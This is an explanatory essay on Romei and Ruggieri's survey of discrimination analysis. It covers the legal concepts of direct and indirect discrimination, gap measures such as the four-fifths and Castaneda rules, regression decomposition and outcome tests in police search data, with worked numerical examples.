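# Romei and Ruggieri's 2014 survey of methods for measuring and testing discrimination

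## What the survey covers and how it sorts the methods

Discrimination analysis uses data to find out whether a set of decisions, such as hirings, loans or police stops, treats some group of people unfairly. Lawyers, economists and statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, largely in separate literatures, and computer scientists joined them in the 2000s. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, by Andrea Romei and Salvatore Ruggieri of the University of Pisa's computer science department, reviews this work. It appeared online in April 2013 and in print in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 2014.

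Romei and Ruggieri had already compiled a shorter annotated bibliography, *Discrimination Data Analysis* (2013), as a chapter in a book on discrimination and privacy. For the survey they rearranged the literature and explained far more of the statistics. They also widened the term "protected group" from groups that anti-discrimination law protects to any group whose treatment researchers examine, whether or not a law names it, so the survey includes studies of how employers treat people who are obese, short or plain.

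Romei and Ruggieri wrote the survey for "researchers and anti-discrimination data analysts", and they offer these readers "a guidance and a glue". They connect the disciplines by how they arrange the material. Most of the main sections start with how researchers collect data, work through some of the techniques, and end with an annotated list of studies, so a reader can see the same tool used in different fields. For instance, one study of mortgages takes a model that economists had built for employers who gradually learn how good their workers are, and applies it to lenders and borrowers. Romei and Ruggieri spend only about a sentence on why the disciplines belong together, saying that discrimination has sociological causes and raises legal, economic, statistical and computing questions. They don't explain what a researcher in one field would get wrong without the others, or propose a method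 that all the fields could share. They chose to leave out purely psychological and sociological studies, although they draw on both fields for a short account of what causes discrimination.

The survey cites 422 works, half of them from 2008–2012 and 73% from 2003–2012. Romei and Ruggieri set out to favour recent work that nobody had yet surveyed, so these figures only weakly support their conclusion that there is "never-ending interest" in the topic. The figures better reflect the survey's strength in covering the decade before it came out. For older research, the survey mostly refers readers to earlier reviews.

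### Sorting by control

The survey sorts methods mainly by how much the analyst controls. In an observational study, the analyst takes records or survey answers as they are. In a quasi-experiment, the analyst fixes a few factors, typically by sending matched applicants to real employers or landlords (an audit study), but does not control who else applies. In an experiment, usually in a laboratory, the analyst sets all the conditions. Control helps rule out other explanations, such as unrecorded differences in experience that may account for a wage gap in census data. But student volunteers playing a game for money in a laboratory may behave quite differently from a personnel manager.

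Most studies are observational, so Romei and Ruggieri split that branch again by setting. They give data mining, the automated search of large datasets for patterns, its own branch, which they call "orthogonal" to the rest. This branch is defined by how the analyst uses the data, which can come from any of the other branches. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013) combined data mining with an observational method in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*. They searched records of research proposals for situations in which women might have fared worse, then tested those situations with regression, the standard observational tool.

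The examples in this table all come from the survey.

| Branch | What the analyst controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: labour | Nothing | Researchers set Americans' answers to questions about racial feeling against the black–white wage gap in each state |
| Observational: racial profiling | Nothing | New York police stopped black and Hispanic people about twice as often as white people, after adjustment for population and crime |
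| Observational: credit and consumer markets | Nothing | On a peer-to-peer lending site, requests with a photograph of a black person were 34% less likely to get funding than those showing a white person |
| Observational: other settings | Nothing | In 1995 a woman seeking a Swedish medical fellowship had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score; data from 2004 showed a small bias the other way |
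| Quasi-experimental | Some factors | Researchers advertised iPods online, with photographs of a black, a white or a tattooed hand holding the product |
| Experimental | All factors, in principle | In a game of trust, Israeli students sent less money to partners of Asian or African origin |
| Data mining | Depends on the data | A program searches loan records for patterns such as refusals of black applicants who want to buy a new car |

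Romei and Ruggieri do not apply the scheme consistently. They list "natural experiments", many of them television game shows, under experiments, although they say that the researcher only observes in these studies. For example, the economist Steven Levitt collected the votes from 161 episodes of *The Weakest Link*, a quiz whose players vote each other out. Levitt chose neither the players nor the rules, so by the survey's criterion this is an observational study. It differs from a study of wage records because we can work out from the show's rules that a player who cares only about money should vote out weak players in the middle rounds and strong ones near the end. This makes it easy to spot votes that follow a player's age or ethnicity instead.

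### The legal concepts, and a mistake about intent

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably on a forbidden ground such as sex or race, as when a restaurant refuses to serve Roma people. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Romei and Ruggieri's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. They say the company required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that needed no literacy, which excluded most black applicants. According to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), the Court prohibited such requirements unless the employer could relate them to job performance, whether or not the employer had meant to discriminate. The idea then influenced European law. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination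 Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) trace its arrival there to the *Bilka-Kaufhaus* case, about a company that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. Such a scheme puts women at a disadvantage without mentioning sex if many more women than men work part-time.

The survey's account of direct discrimination is wrong for the European Union. Romei and Ruggieri write that direct discrimination "is intentional" and that the complainant "has to demonstrate the intent to discriminate", for instance with a sign on the door or a witness. They had also called it intentional in the bibliography. Their account is roughly right for the United States, where, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected trait.

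The survey's definition of discrimination closely follows the wording of the EU's Racial Equality Directive, which does not mention intent. In the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, published jointly by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Council of Europe, the test has three elements: less favourable treatment, a comparison with someone in a similar situation, and a protected ground as the reason for the treatment. According to the handbook, neither prejudice nor an intention to discriminate affects the result. Intention is also immaterial in UK law, as *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains.

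A rule can discriminate directly without naming the protected trait. A French bank gave special benefits to employees who married but refused them to a man who had entered a civil partnership with another man. Same-sex couples in France could not marry at the time, and the EU Court of Justice found direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, although the bank had considered only marital status.

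The correction matters for an analyst working on European cases. Anyone who follows the survey would dismiss a claim of direct discrimination for lack of proof about motive, when the claim requires showing that the protected trait was the reason for the treatment. The defences also differ, since EU law allows only a few narrow exceptions for direct discrimination and a much broader justification for indirect discrimination. It can be hard to tell which kind of discrimination a rule involves. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a Danish law that aims to reduce the share of public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for these areas is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). The European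 Database of Asylum Law reported that the law may amount to direct or indirect discrimination.

The survey groups these defences under the term "objective justification". A film company may advertise for a man to play a male character, because being male is a genuine requirement of the job. A haulage firm may require a truck-driving licence even if fewer women than men hold one, because the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Romei and Ruggieri give "business necessity" as another name for the film company's defence, but US law uses that phrase for cases like the haulage firm's, such as *Griggs*.

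Romei and Ruggieri also warn of a false justification they call reverse tokenism. A bank that turns away immigrants might also refuse a loan to one well-qualified local applicant, then cite that refusal as proof of equal treatment. The bank uses the local applicant as a comparator, the person with whom someone alleging discrimination is compared. This could mislead an analyst who relies on only a few comparators.

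Statistics usually serve as prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side rebuts it. Under a US guideline, for example, there is prima facie evidence of discrimination if a protected group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the other group's rate. The burden of proof then moves to the defendant, who has to justify the practice or show that no discrimination occurred. Romei and Ruggieri connect statistics mainly with indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues point out that a claimant doesn't need statistics even in an indirect claim. In a direct claim, they add, the evidence may be a comparator who was treated better, or a hypothetical comparator if no real one exists.

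The two kinds of discrimination reflect two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike and ignoring irrelevant traits. Substantive equality means fair outcomes, which may require decision makers to take account of the disadvantages that come with belonging to a group. Affirmative action and the ban on indirect discrimination are both based on substantive equality. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, from a case before the Court of Justice. The requirement satisfies formal equality because it applies to every applicant, but it excludes a large majority of women.

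People also belong to more than one group. Romei and Ruggieri speak of multiple discrimination when a person suffers on different grounds on different occasions, and of compound discrimination when the grounds add up at the same time, as for migrant women who are underemployed like other migrants and underpaid like other women. Intersectional discrimination is a distinct harm that neither ground explains alone, such as the harm from a stereotype that people apply to black women but not to white women or black men. An analyst who compares women with men, and then black people with white people, can miss it, and so can a court. In *Parris*, decided three years after the survey appeared, the Court of Justice held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination if the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground separately.

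### Three causes and a cycle

Romei and Ruggieri distinguish three causes of discrimination by what the decision maker knows. Prejudice needs no information about the individual or the group. Social distance, negative stereotypes and negative feelings sustain it and reinforce one another. Statistical thinking, which the bibliography called "rational racism", uses the group's average in place of missing information about the individual. In lack of awareness, the decision maker knows the individual but not how the decision affects the group, perhaps out of indifference or because nobody checks the outcomes. They classify unconscious bias as lack of awareness, but it fits badly there because a manager who unknowingly prefers white faces is closer to prejudice than to poor planning. None of the three causes excuses direct discrimination in EU law, since motive is irrelevant.

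Economists have turned the first two into models. In Gary Becker's model of taste-based discrimination, a prejudiced employer dislikes employing people from the protected group and acts as if doing so added to their wage. If the dislike is equivalent to two dollars an hour, the employer will hire a woman only if she accepts at least two dollars an hour less than an equally productive man. An unprejudiced competitor can hire the same woman for less than a man and make a higher profit, so in a competitive market the prejudiced firms should eventually disappear. The evidence for this is mixed. One study of Japanese companies found that those with more women did not necessarily perform better in a competitive market.

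Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps began the work on statistical discrimination. Here the employer dislikes no one but cannot tell, when hiring, how productive an applicant will be, and so sets the wage by the average productivity of the applicant's group. A woman who is as productive as a male colleague earns less if her group's average is lower. Better information about individuals should shrink this gap but would not change an employer's distaste. Many attempts to tell statistical discrimination from distaste in data use that difference.

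Discrimination driven by customers' prejudice does not fit neatly into either the statistical or the taste-based model. In their discussion of causes, Romei and Ruggieri use an employer who avoids black staff for fear of losing customers as an example of statistical thinking. In their discussion of the labour market, they class customers' prejudice as taste-based discrimination. Both descriptions are defensible, since the employer is calculating and the customers are prejudiced. But competition does not drive out this kind of discrimination, because a firm can profit by catering to its customers' dislikes. A finding of taste-based discrimination therefore explains little unless the analyst specifies whose taste it was.

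Romei and Ruggieri also object that both models take the group's average productivity as given. They describe a vicious cycle in which prejudice leaves a group poorer or less educated, and other people then take that disadvantage as proof that the group is inferior. The fear of confirming a stereotype can itself make people perform worse.

Romei and Ruggieri use the idea to criticize a study by Ana Balsa and colleagues of why patients' race affected American doctors' diagnoses. Once the researchers accounted for what doctors already knew about how common a disease was among similar patients, the effect of race on diagnoses of high blood pressure fell by 75%. The usual reading is that this part of the gap was statistical discrimination. Romei and Ruggieri reply that if earlier diagnoses were biased, the doctors' knowledge of who tends to have the disease was biased too, and the calculation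 had used past discrimination to explain present discrimination.

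## Measuring a gap between groups in decision records

Discrimination cases often start from a gap between groups in a table of decisions. How large the gap is, and how serious it looks, depends on whom the analyst counts, which measure and threshold they use, and which other factors they allow for. Suppose 200 people from a protected group and 300 others apply for a company's training programme, and the company turns down 60 from each group.

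| | Denied | Accepted | Total | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Others | 60 | 240 | 300 | 20% |
| All applicants | 120 | 380 | 500 | 24% |

### Whom to count

In this table, the relevant population, within which the analyst compares the groups, is the applicants. Romei and Ruggieri note that a case about jury selection may instead call for the whole population of a state, and a case about hiring for everyone eligible for the job. The choice can decide the case because it changes the size of the gap. The protected group makes up 37% of the people the company accepts, which is 3 percentage points below its share of applicants (40%). If half of the qualified workers in the area belong to the group, the shortfall is 13 points. Qualified workers are the better comparison if the company's reputation discourages people from applying, while applicants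 are better if people stay away for reasons unrelated to the company.

Courts reject some comparisons between groups. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, describes a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. The cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the company's other workers mostly white, and a lower court treated that contrast as prima facie evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contrast did not show who was qualified for the other jobs or had applied for them.

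The choice also matters in research. Doris Weichselbaumer and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer compared 263 papers on the gender wage gap and found smaller gaps in studies of new entrants to the labour market, public employees or people in high-prestige jobs.

Pooling decision records can mislead even when they cover the right people. Romei and Ruggieri cite a 1975 study by Peter Bickel and colleagues of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. The university as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but the gap disappeared when the researchers looked at each department separately. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

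The same could be true of the training programme. Suppose the company runs it at two sites, and each site makes its own decisions:

| Site | Protected group denied | Others denied | Denial rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 48 of 120 | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Suburb | 12 of 80 | 36 of 240 | 15% |

The totals are the same as before, yet neither site treats the groups differently. The Mantel–Haenszel test is a standard way to check this. For each site, the analyst works out how many protected applicants would be denied if group made no difference, then adds up the differences between these numbers and the actual ones. Here the expected numbers are 48 and 12, the same as the actual numbers, so the test shows no gap between the groups within the sites.

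Romei and Ruggieri conclude that the departmental figures are the correct ones for Berkeley because the departments made the decisions. That is right for a claim against the departments, but a university also decides how many places each department gets, and a company decides how many each site gets. If the company gave the city site few places because of who applies there, the pooled table would be the better evidence.

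### How to express the difference

Analysts can summarize the original table in several ways. The last column below follows Romei and Ruggieri, who call it only an approximation because the parties may argue about the measure at trial.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 | UK legislation |
| Risk ratio | 0.30 ÷ 0.20 | 1.5 | EU Court of Justice |
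| Relative chance | 0.70 ÷ 0.80 | 0.875 | US law and courts |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 ÷ 0.875 | 1.71 | Legal researchers |

The odds ratio compares the odds of denial, which are 60 to 140 for the protected group and 60 to 240 for the others. It is close to the risk ratio when denials are rare.

The measures can rank two companies in opposite orders. If a second company denies 4% of protected applicants and 1% of others, its risk ratio is 4, far worse than the first company's 1.5. But its risk difference is only 0.03 and its relative chance is 0.97, both better than the first company's. A defendant who denies few people will therefore prefer the ratio of acceptance rates, while a claimant will prefer the ratio of denial rates.

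An analyst can also compare the protected group with the average for all applicants. This shrinks the gap in the training example from 0.10 to 0.06, because the protected group is 40% of the pool and pulls the average towards its own rate.

### How large a gap counts

Some gap will usually appear by chance, so analysts put an interval around it. For the risk difference, the survey gives the Wald interval, which relies on the bell-shaped normal distribution. At the 95% level it is

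(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two denial rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the training programme this gives about 0.02 to 0.18. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.35, and the analyst could not rule out chance.

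The normal approximation becomes unreliable when the counts are small. Romei and Ruggieri list several corrections, including one that adds roughly one imaginary person to each cell of the table. They also list exact methods, which use the true probabilities of the possible counts but take more computing.

A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter in law. The EU Court of Justice requires a substantial gap but hasn't set a figure. US law has two well-known thresholds, and the training programme passes both.

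The four-fifths rule treats a relative chance below 0.8 as evidence of indirect discrimination, and the company's is 0.875. Romei and Ruggieri add that the figure should be below 0.8 at some confidence level, typically 95%. The rule does not require this, and such a requirement would make a claim much harder to prove. A claimant against the company could rely on a qualification that Romei and Ruggieri leave out. Under the guidelines that contain the rule, a smaller gap may count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

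The Castaneda rule, from a 1977 case about jury selection, compares the number of people selected from the protected group with the number that random selection would produce on average. The group makes up 40% of the applicants, so a random choice of 380 people would include an average of 152 from the group. The company accepted 140, a shortfall of 12. One standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(380 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 9.5 people. The shortfall is about 1.3 standard deviations, below the threshold of three that Romei and Ruggieri give.

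The statistically significant gap comes to only 1.3 standard deviations because the jury formula assumes that the people selected are a tiny fraction of the population, as jurors are. This company accepted three-quarters of its applicants, so the number selected from each group would vary much less by chance. Allowing for this gives a standard deviation of about 4.7 people and a shortfall of about 2.6 standard deviations. The survey applies the jury formula to the two-by-two table without warning of this assumption. The Supreme Court's wording was "two or three standard deviations", so the corrected figure is borderline.

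The result also depends on the relevant population. If half the local workforce belongs to the protected group, the expected number is 190 and the shortfall is about 5.1 standard deviations.

### The four-fifths rule in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is still formally in effect, but the US agency mainly responsible for it is abandoning it. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026), President Trump directed the government in 2025 to reconsider investigations based on disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules for programmes that receive federal money.

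In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to balance their numbers. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. On the office's reading, unequal effects matter only as a sign of likely intent. A claimant must show which practice caused the gap. The employer then needs only a rational business purpose, and the claimant has to prove that an equally effective alternative would have less impact. The office presumes that high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court ruled against such a requirement in *Griggs*.

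The opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability will remain even if the Guidelines are withdrawn. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

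According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027. It appears not to have done so by early December. The rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines, but the federal personnel office has already removed references to them from its hiring rules (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). The White House's regulatory office has renewed its approval of the record-keeping that the Guidelines require (DirectEmployers, 2026).

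Analysts may also lose data. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end a requirement, dating from 1966, that employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces.

### Tests that adjust to the size of the group

A fixed threshold doesn't account for group size. If a company accepts 80% of a large group and four out of five people from a small one, the relative chance is 1. If it turns down one more person from the small group, the relative chance falls to 0.75 and the company fails the four-fifths rule. The problem is worse when analysts look at groups defined by several traits, such as older black women, because these groups are smaller.

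Ferrara (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that analysts should replace fixed thresholds with tests that account for group size. The method also appears in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a conference paper by Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025). It starts from the difference between a group's acceptance rate and everyone else's. If every cell of the two-by-two table contains at least 30 people, the analyst uses a Wald test.

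Otherwise the analyst uses a Bayesian test, which starts from an assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. By default, the starting assumption favours no particular rates. A computer then draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts, calculates the gap for each set and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If that range excludes zero, the result counts as a violation.

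Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before the test becomes useless. If a system denies 30% of people overall, at least six members of a group of ten must be denied for the gap to be significant. If it denies 50%, at least nine must be denied. If it denies 90%, a group of fewer than 35 can never show a significant disadvantage, even if every member is denied, so finding no significant disadvantage in such a group is not evidence of fair treatment.

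They tried the method on models trained with two standard datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about incomes in the US census, and compared it with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the difference in rates. In one small group of defendants, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the new test consistently found no significant gap. In a large group from the census data, the test detected a gap that was below 0.1. For another census group, the test's result also depended on the split.

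Ferrara describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule is about their ratio. Acceptance rates of 5% and 10% differ by only 0.05, yet they fail the rule because their ratio is 0.5, well below 0.8. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, since a limit on the ratio also ignores group size.

Much of the method in Ferrara's thesis was already available in 2013. Ferrara proves a theorem to justify the Wald interval, but the result simplifies to the formula in Romei and Ruggieri's survey, so both give 0.02 to 0.18 for the training programme. For small groups, Romei and Ruggieri pointed to exact methods. They also noted that statisticians seldom used Bayesian methods in legal cases. Ferrara adds minimum group sizes and a clear rule for switching between methods, which would help someone planning an audit.

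Testing cannot replace thresholds entirely, because in a large dataset even a trivial gap is statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, denial rates of 20.5% and 20% differ significantly, though the relative chance is 0.99. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, an analyst who tests 100 groups should expect about five, even if the system treats them all alike.

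### Regression and the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition

A two-by-two table can't easily handle outcomes such as wages, or many other factors at once. Economists use regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant. The basic wage model is

ln W = c + aR + b₁P₁ + … + bₙPₙ + e

Here W is a worker's wage, and R is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for others. The Ps are characteristics such as schooling and experience, c is a constant, and e is the part the model doesn't explain. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of a few very high wages. If a is −0.10, protected workers earn about 10% less than others with the same recorded characteristics. For yes-or-no decisions, analysts use logit regression, a version that works with odds. With no other factors included, it gives the same odds ratio of 1.71 for the training programme.

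This model assumes that a year of schooling raises everyone's wages by the same proportion. The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca published separately in 1973, drops that assumption. The analyst fits a regression for each group and splits the difference in average log wages:

ln Wᵤ − ln Wₚ = Σ bₚ(Xᵤ − Xₚ) + Σ Xᵤ(bᵤ − bₚ) + (cᵤ − cₚ)

The letters u and p stand for the unprotected and protected groups, and the log wages and the Xs are group averages. Each b is the return to a characteristic, or how much one more unit of it adds to the log wage. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from differences in the groups' characteristics. The rest, called the unexplained part, comes from differences in their returns and constants.

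Suppose schooling is the only characteristic. The unprotected group averages 14 years with a return of 0.10, the protected group averages 12 years with a return of 0.08, and the constants are equal. The total gap is 14 × 0.10 − 12 × 0.08 = 0.44. The explained part is 0.08 × (14 − 12) = 0.16, and the unexplained part is 14 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.28.

The split depends on which group's return to schooling the analyst uses to value the two extra years. At the unprotected group's return of 0.10, the explained part rises to 0.20 and the unexplained part falls to 0.24. The right choice depends on what everyone would earn without discrimination, which the analyst can't tell from the data. Romei and Ruggieri mention later refinements of the formula but do not explain this ambiguity.

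Romei and Ruggieri also write that discrimination exists if the two groups' returns differ significantly. This claim is stronger than a warning they quote earlier, from the sociologist Lincoln Quillian, would allow. Quillian argues that a decomposition shows how much of a gap the measured factors can account for, but that the remainder is not a measure of discrimination as such, because it is hard to know whether the analyst has included every important factor.

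### How controls mislead

Adding a control, a factor that the analyst holds constant, can correct or distort an estimate. Romei and Ruggieri describe three mistakes analysts can make with controls.

Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a factor related to both group membership and the outcome. Suppose the unprotected workers in the schooling example also have five more years of experience on average, and each year adds 0.02 to anyone's log wage. Experience then accounts for 0.10 of the gap, and an analyst without data on it could mistake that part for discrimination. If the protected workers have more experience instead, leaving it out hides part of the gap.

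Included-variable bias arises when discrimination has shaped a control variable. If an employer gives bonuses only to workers outside the protected group, an analyst who controls for past bonuses will attribute some of the unequal pay to bonuses instead of discrimination. Romei and Ruggieri attribute this bias to discrimination before people enter the labour market, but their example is a bonus that workers receive on the job. Job grade is a common and difficult case because it may reflect either responsibility or whom the employer chose to promote. Adding it can shrink the unexplained part of the pay gap by the same amount in either case, so the analyst can't tell from the regression whether adding it removed an error or hid discrimination.

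The third error is to control for something that is related to group membership but isn't a legitimate reason for paying people differently. Romei and Ruggieri call this diverting-variables bias. Their example is the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, a cognitive skills test given to adolescents in a long-running US survey. Derek Neal and William Johnson found that controlling for the test score greatly reduces the wage gap between black and white workers. But researchers disagree about what the test measures, with suggestions ranging from intelligence to the quality of schooling.

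If the score reflects poor schools, whether to include it depends on the question. Someone asking whether employers pay equally skilled workers equally has a reason to include it, as long as it measures skills that matter for the job. But it should be left out when the question is how much discrimination of every kind has lowered black workers' pay, because some of that effect may come through unequal schooling.

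When a relevant factor is missing from the records, an analyst can still work out how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. Romei and Ruggieri cite work on this question by the statistician Joseph Gastwirth. A simple version of the method goes back to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used it to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. To explain all of the training programme's risk ratio of 1.5, an unrecorded yes-or-no factor would have to be at least 1.5 times as common among protected applicants as among others and make denial at least 1.5 times as likely. Applying to the city site meets both conditions, because protected applicants were three times as likely as others to apply there and the city site denied people about 2.7 times as often as the suburban one.

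## Testing whether a gap is discrimination

An analyst may know how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a gap without knowing whether that factor exists. Researchers therefore look for evidence that depends less on complete records, by checking how decisions turned out, sending in test applicants, or studying a setting whose rules they know.

| Design | What the researcher controls | Cost | How it can fail |
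|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Nothing | Low, if someone recorded the outcomes | Averages can hide how people decided borderline cases |
| Audit with human testers | The testers' traits, as far as matching and training allow | High | Testers differ in unnoticed ways and know the purpose |
| Audit with CVs | Everything in the application | Low per application | It stops at the callback, and names may suggest more than race |
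| Laboratory experiment | The task, the information and who meets whom | Low | Volunteers may behave differently outside the laboratory |
| Natural experiment | Nothing, but the rules are known | Low | The people and the setting may be unusual |

### Hit rates on a Maryland highway

In 1995 and 1996, black drivers made up about 18% of drivers on a stretch of I-95 in Maryland but 80% of those state police searched there. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) asked whether prejudice explained the difference. They used records of 1,590 searches on that road up to January 1999, which the police kept under a lawsuit settlement. The records left out much of what officers see, such as a driver's nervousness, so a regression could have had omitted-variable bias.

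They used an outcome test instead, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker. The test compares hit rates, the shares of searches that find drugs. If officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, searches of black drivers should find drugs less often.

Officers and drivers react to each other, so the model covers both:

officer's expected gain from a search = P(G | c, r) − tᵣ

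driver's expected gain from carrying drugs = (1 − γ)u − γj

P(G | c, r) is the chance that a driver of race r, with other visible characteristics c, is carrying drugs. The officer's cost of searching a driver of race r is tᵣ, and a prejudiced officer acts as if this cost were lower for one race. The chance of a search is γ, the driver's gain from carrying drugs if not searched is u, and the driver's loss if police find them is j.

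Suppose a search is worthwhile if the driver is at least 30% likely to have drugs. If 40% of one type of driver carried drugs, officers would search every driver of that type, and carrying drugs would no longer be worthwhile. If only 20% did, officers would search none of them, and more would start carrying drugs. The share carrying drugs therefore settles at 30%, and the search rate settles at γ = u/(u + j), where carrying drugs brings no gain on average.

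Search rates can therefore differ by race even when officers are not prejudiced. If j is 4 for everyone, but u is 1 for white drivers and 1.5 for black drivers, police search 20% of white drivers and 27% of black drivers. Yet 30% of each group carry drugs, because that rate depends only on the officers' costs. The rate is the same for every combination of other characteristics, so the analyst can compare overall hit rates without knowing what the officers saw.

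Police found drugs in 34% of searches of black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The difference between black and white drivers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), and Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against black drivers. The lower rate for Hispanic drivers suggested prejudice against them, although it came from only 97 searches. Romei and Ruggieri leave out the Hispanic result when they report "no racial prejudice in general".

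Police can take race into account and still have equal hit rates. In the model, unprejudiced officers may search black drivers more often because they expect more of them to carry drugs, which is statistical discrimination. Innocent black drivers are then searched more often than innocent white drivers, which Knowles and colleagues themselves call unfair. Equal hit rates would not be a defence in EU law, where motive is irrelevant to direct discrimination.

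The result also depended on which roads were studied. The settlement covered searches throughout Maryland, and Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, analysed all of them. Over the same years, the hit rate was 35% for white drivers, 29% for black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. From 1995 to 2006 the gaps were wider, with hit rates of 38%, 28% and 8%. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on I-95 because the lawsuit was mainly about that road. Adjusting for location removed about a fifth of the gap between black and white drivers, possibly because police search more people of every race in high-crime areas and so find drugs less often there.

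### Why average hit rates can mislead

In the model, every driver police might search is equally likely to have drugs if the cost of a search is the same. In reality, some drivers look much more suspicious than others. This creates the problem of infra-marginality: prejudice shows in the borderline cases, where an officer only just decides to search, but the hit rate also includes the obvious ones.

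Equal hit rates can hide prejudice. Suppose officers search white drivers who are at least 30% likely to have drugs, but black drivers who are at least 10% likely. If all the white drivers they search are 30% likely to have drugs, while half the black drivers they search are 10% likely and half are 50% likely, the hit rate, or share of searches that find drugs, is 30% for both groups.

Infra-marginality can also make an outcome test indicate discrimination where there is none. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, describe a bank that lends to anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because the groups have different mixes of safe and risky applicants. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank held the first group to a higher standard.

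Romei and Ruggieri mention infra-marginality when they discuss police searches but overlook it when they discuss mortgages. They cite a study in which black borrowers defaulted more often, and write that this "then justifies higher credit denial or interest rates". A higher default rate doesn't justify either, because black borrowers could default more on average even if the bank held them to a stricter standard.

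The Maryland results also depend on the model. Dharmapala and Ross (2004), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, allowed for offenders whom police never see and for offences of different severity. They found that the I-95 data could then fit prejudice against black men, no prejudice, or reverse discrimination, depending on the equilibrium that police and drivers reach.

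Researchers have tried several ways to study borderline cases. Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang compared officers of different races, which can show that some officers are biased relative to others but not whether all of them are biased. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can compare strict and lenient judges to estimate outcomes in borderline cases, but few settings assign cases this way. Even a valid test of borderline cases detects only a limited kind of bias, which Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defines as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination.

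*The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) helped to develop threshold tests, which estimate how risk is distributed within each group and the level of risk at which officers act. Gaebler and Goel object that the data alone are not enough to determine these estimates, so the result depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the risk distribution.

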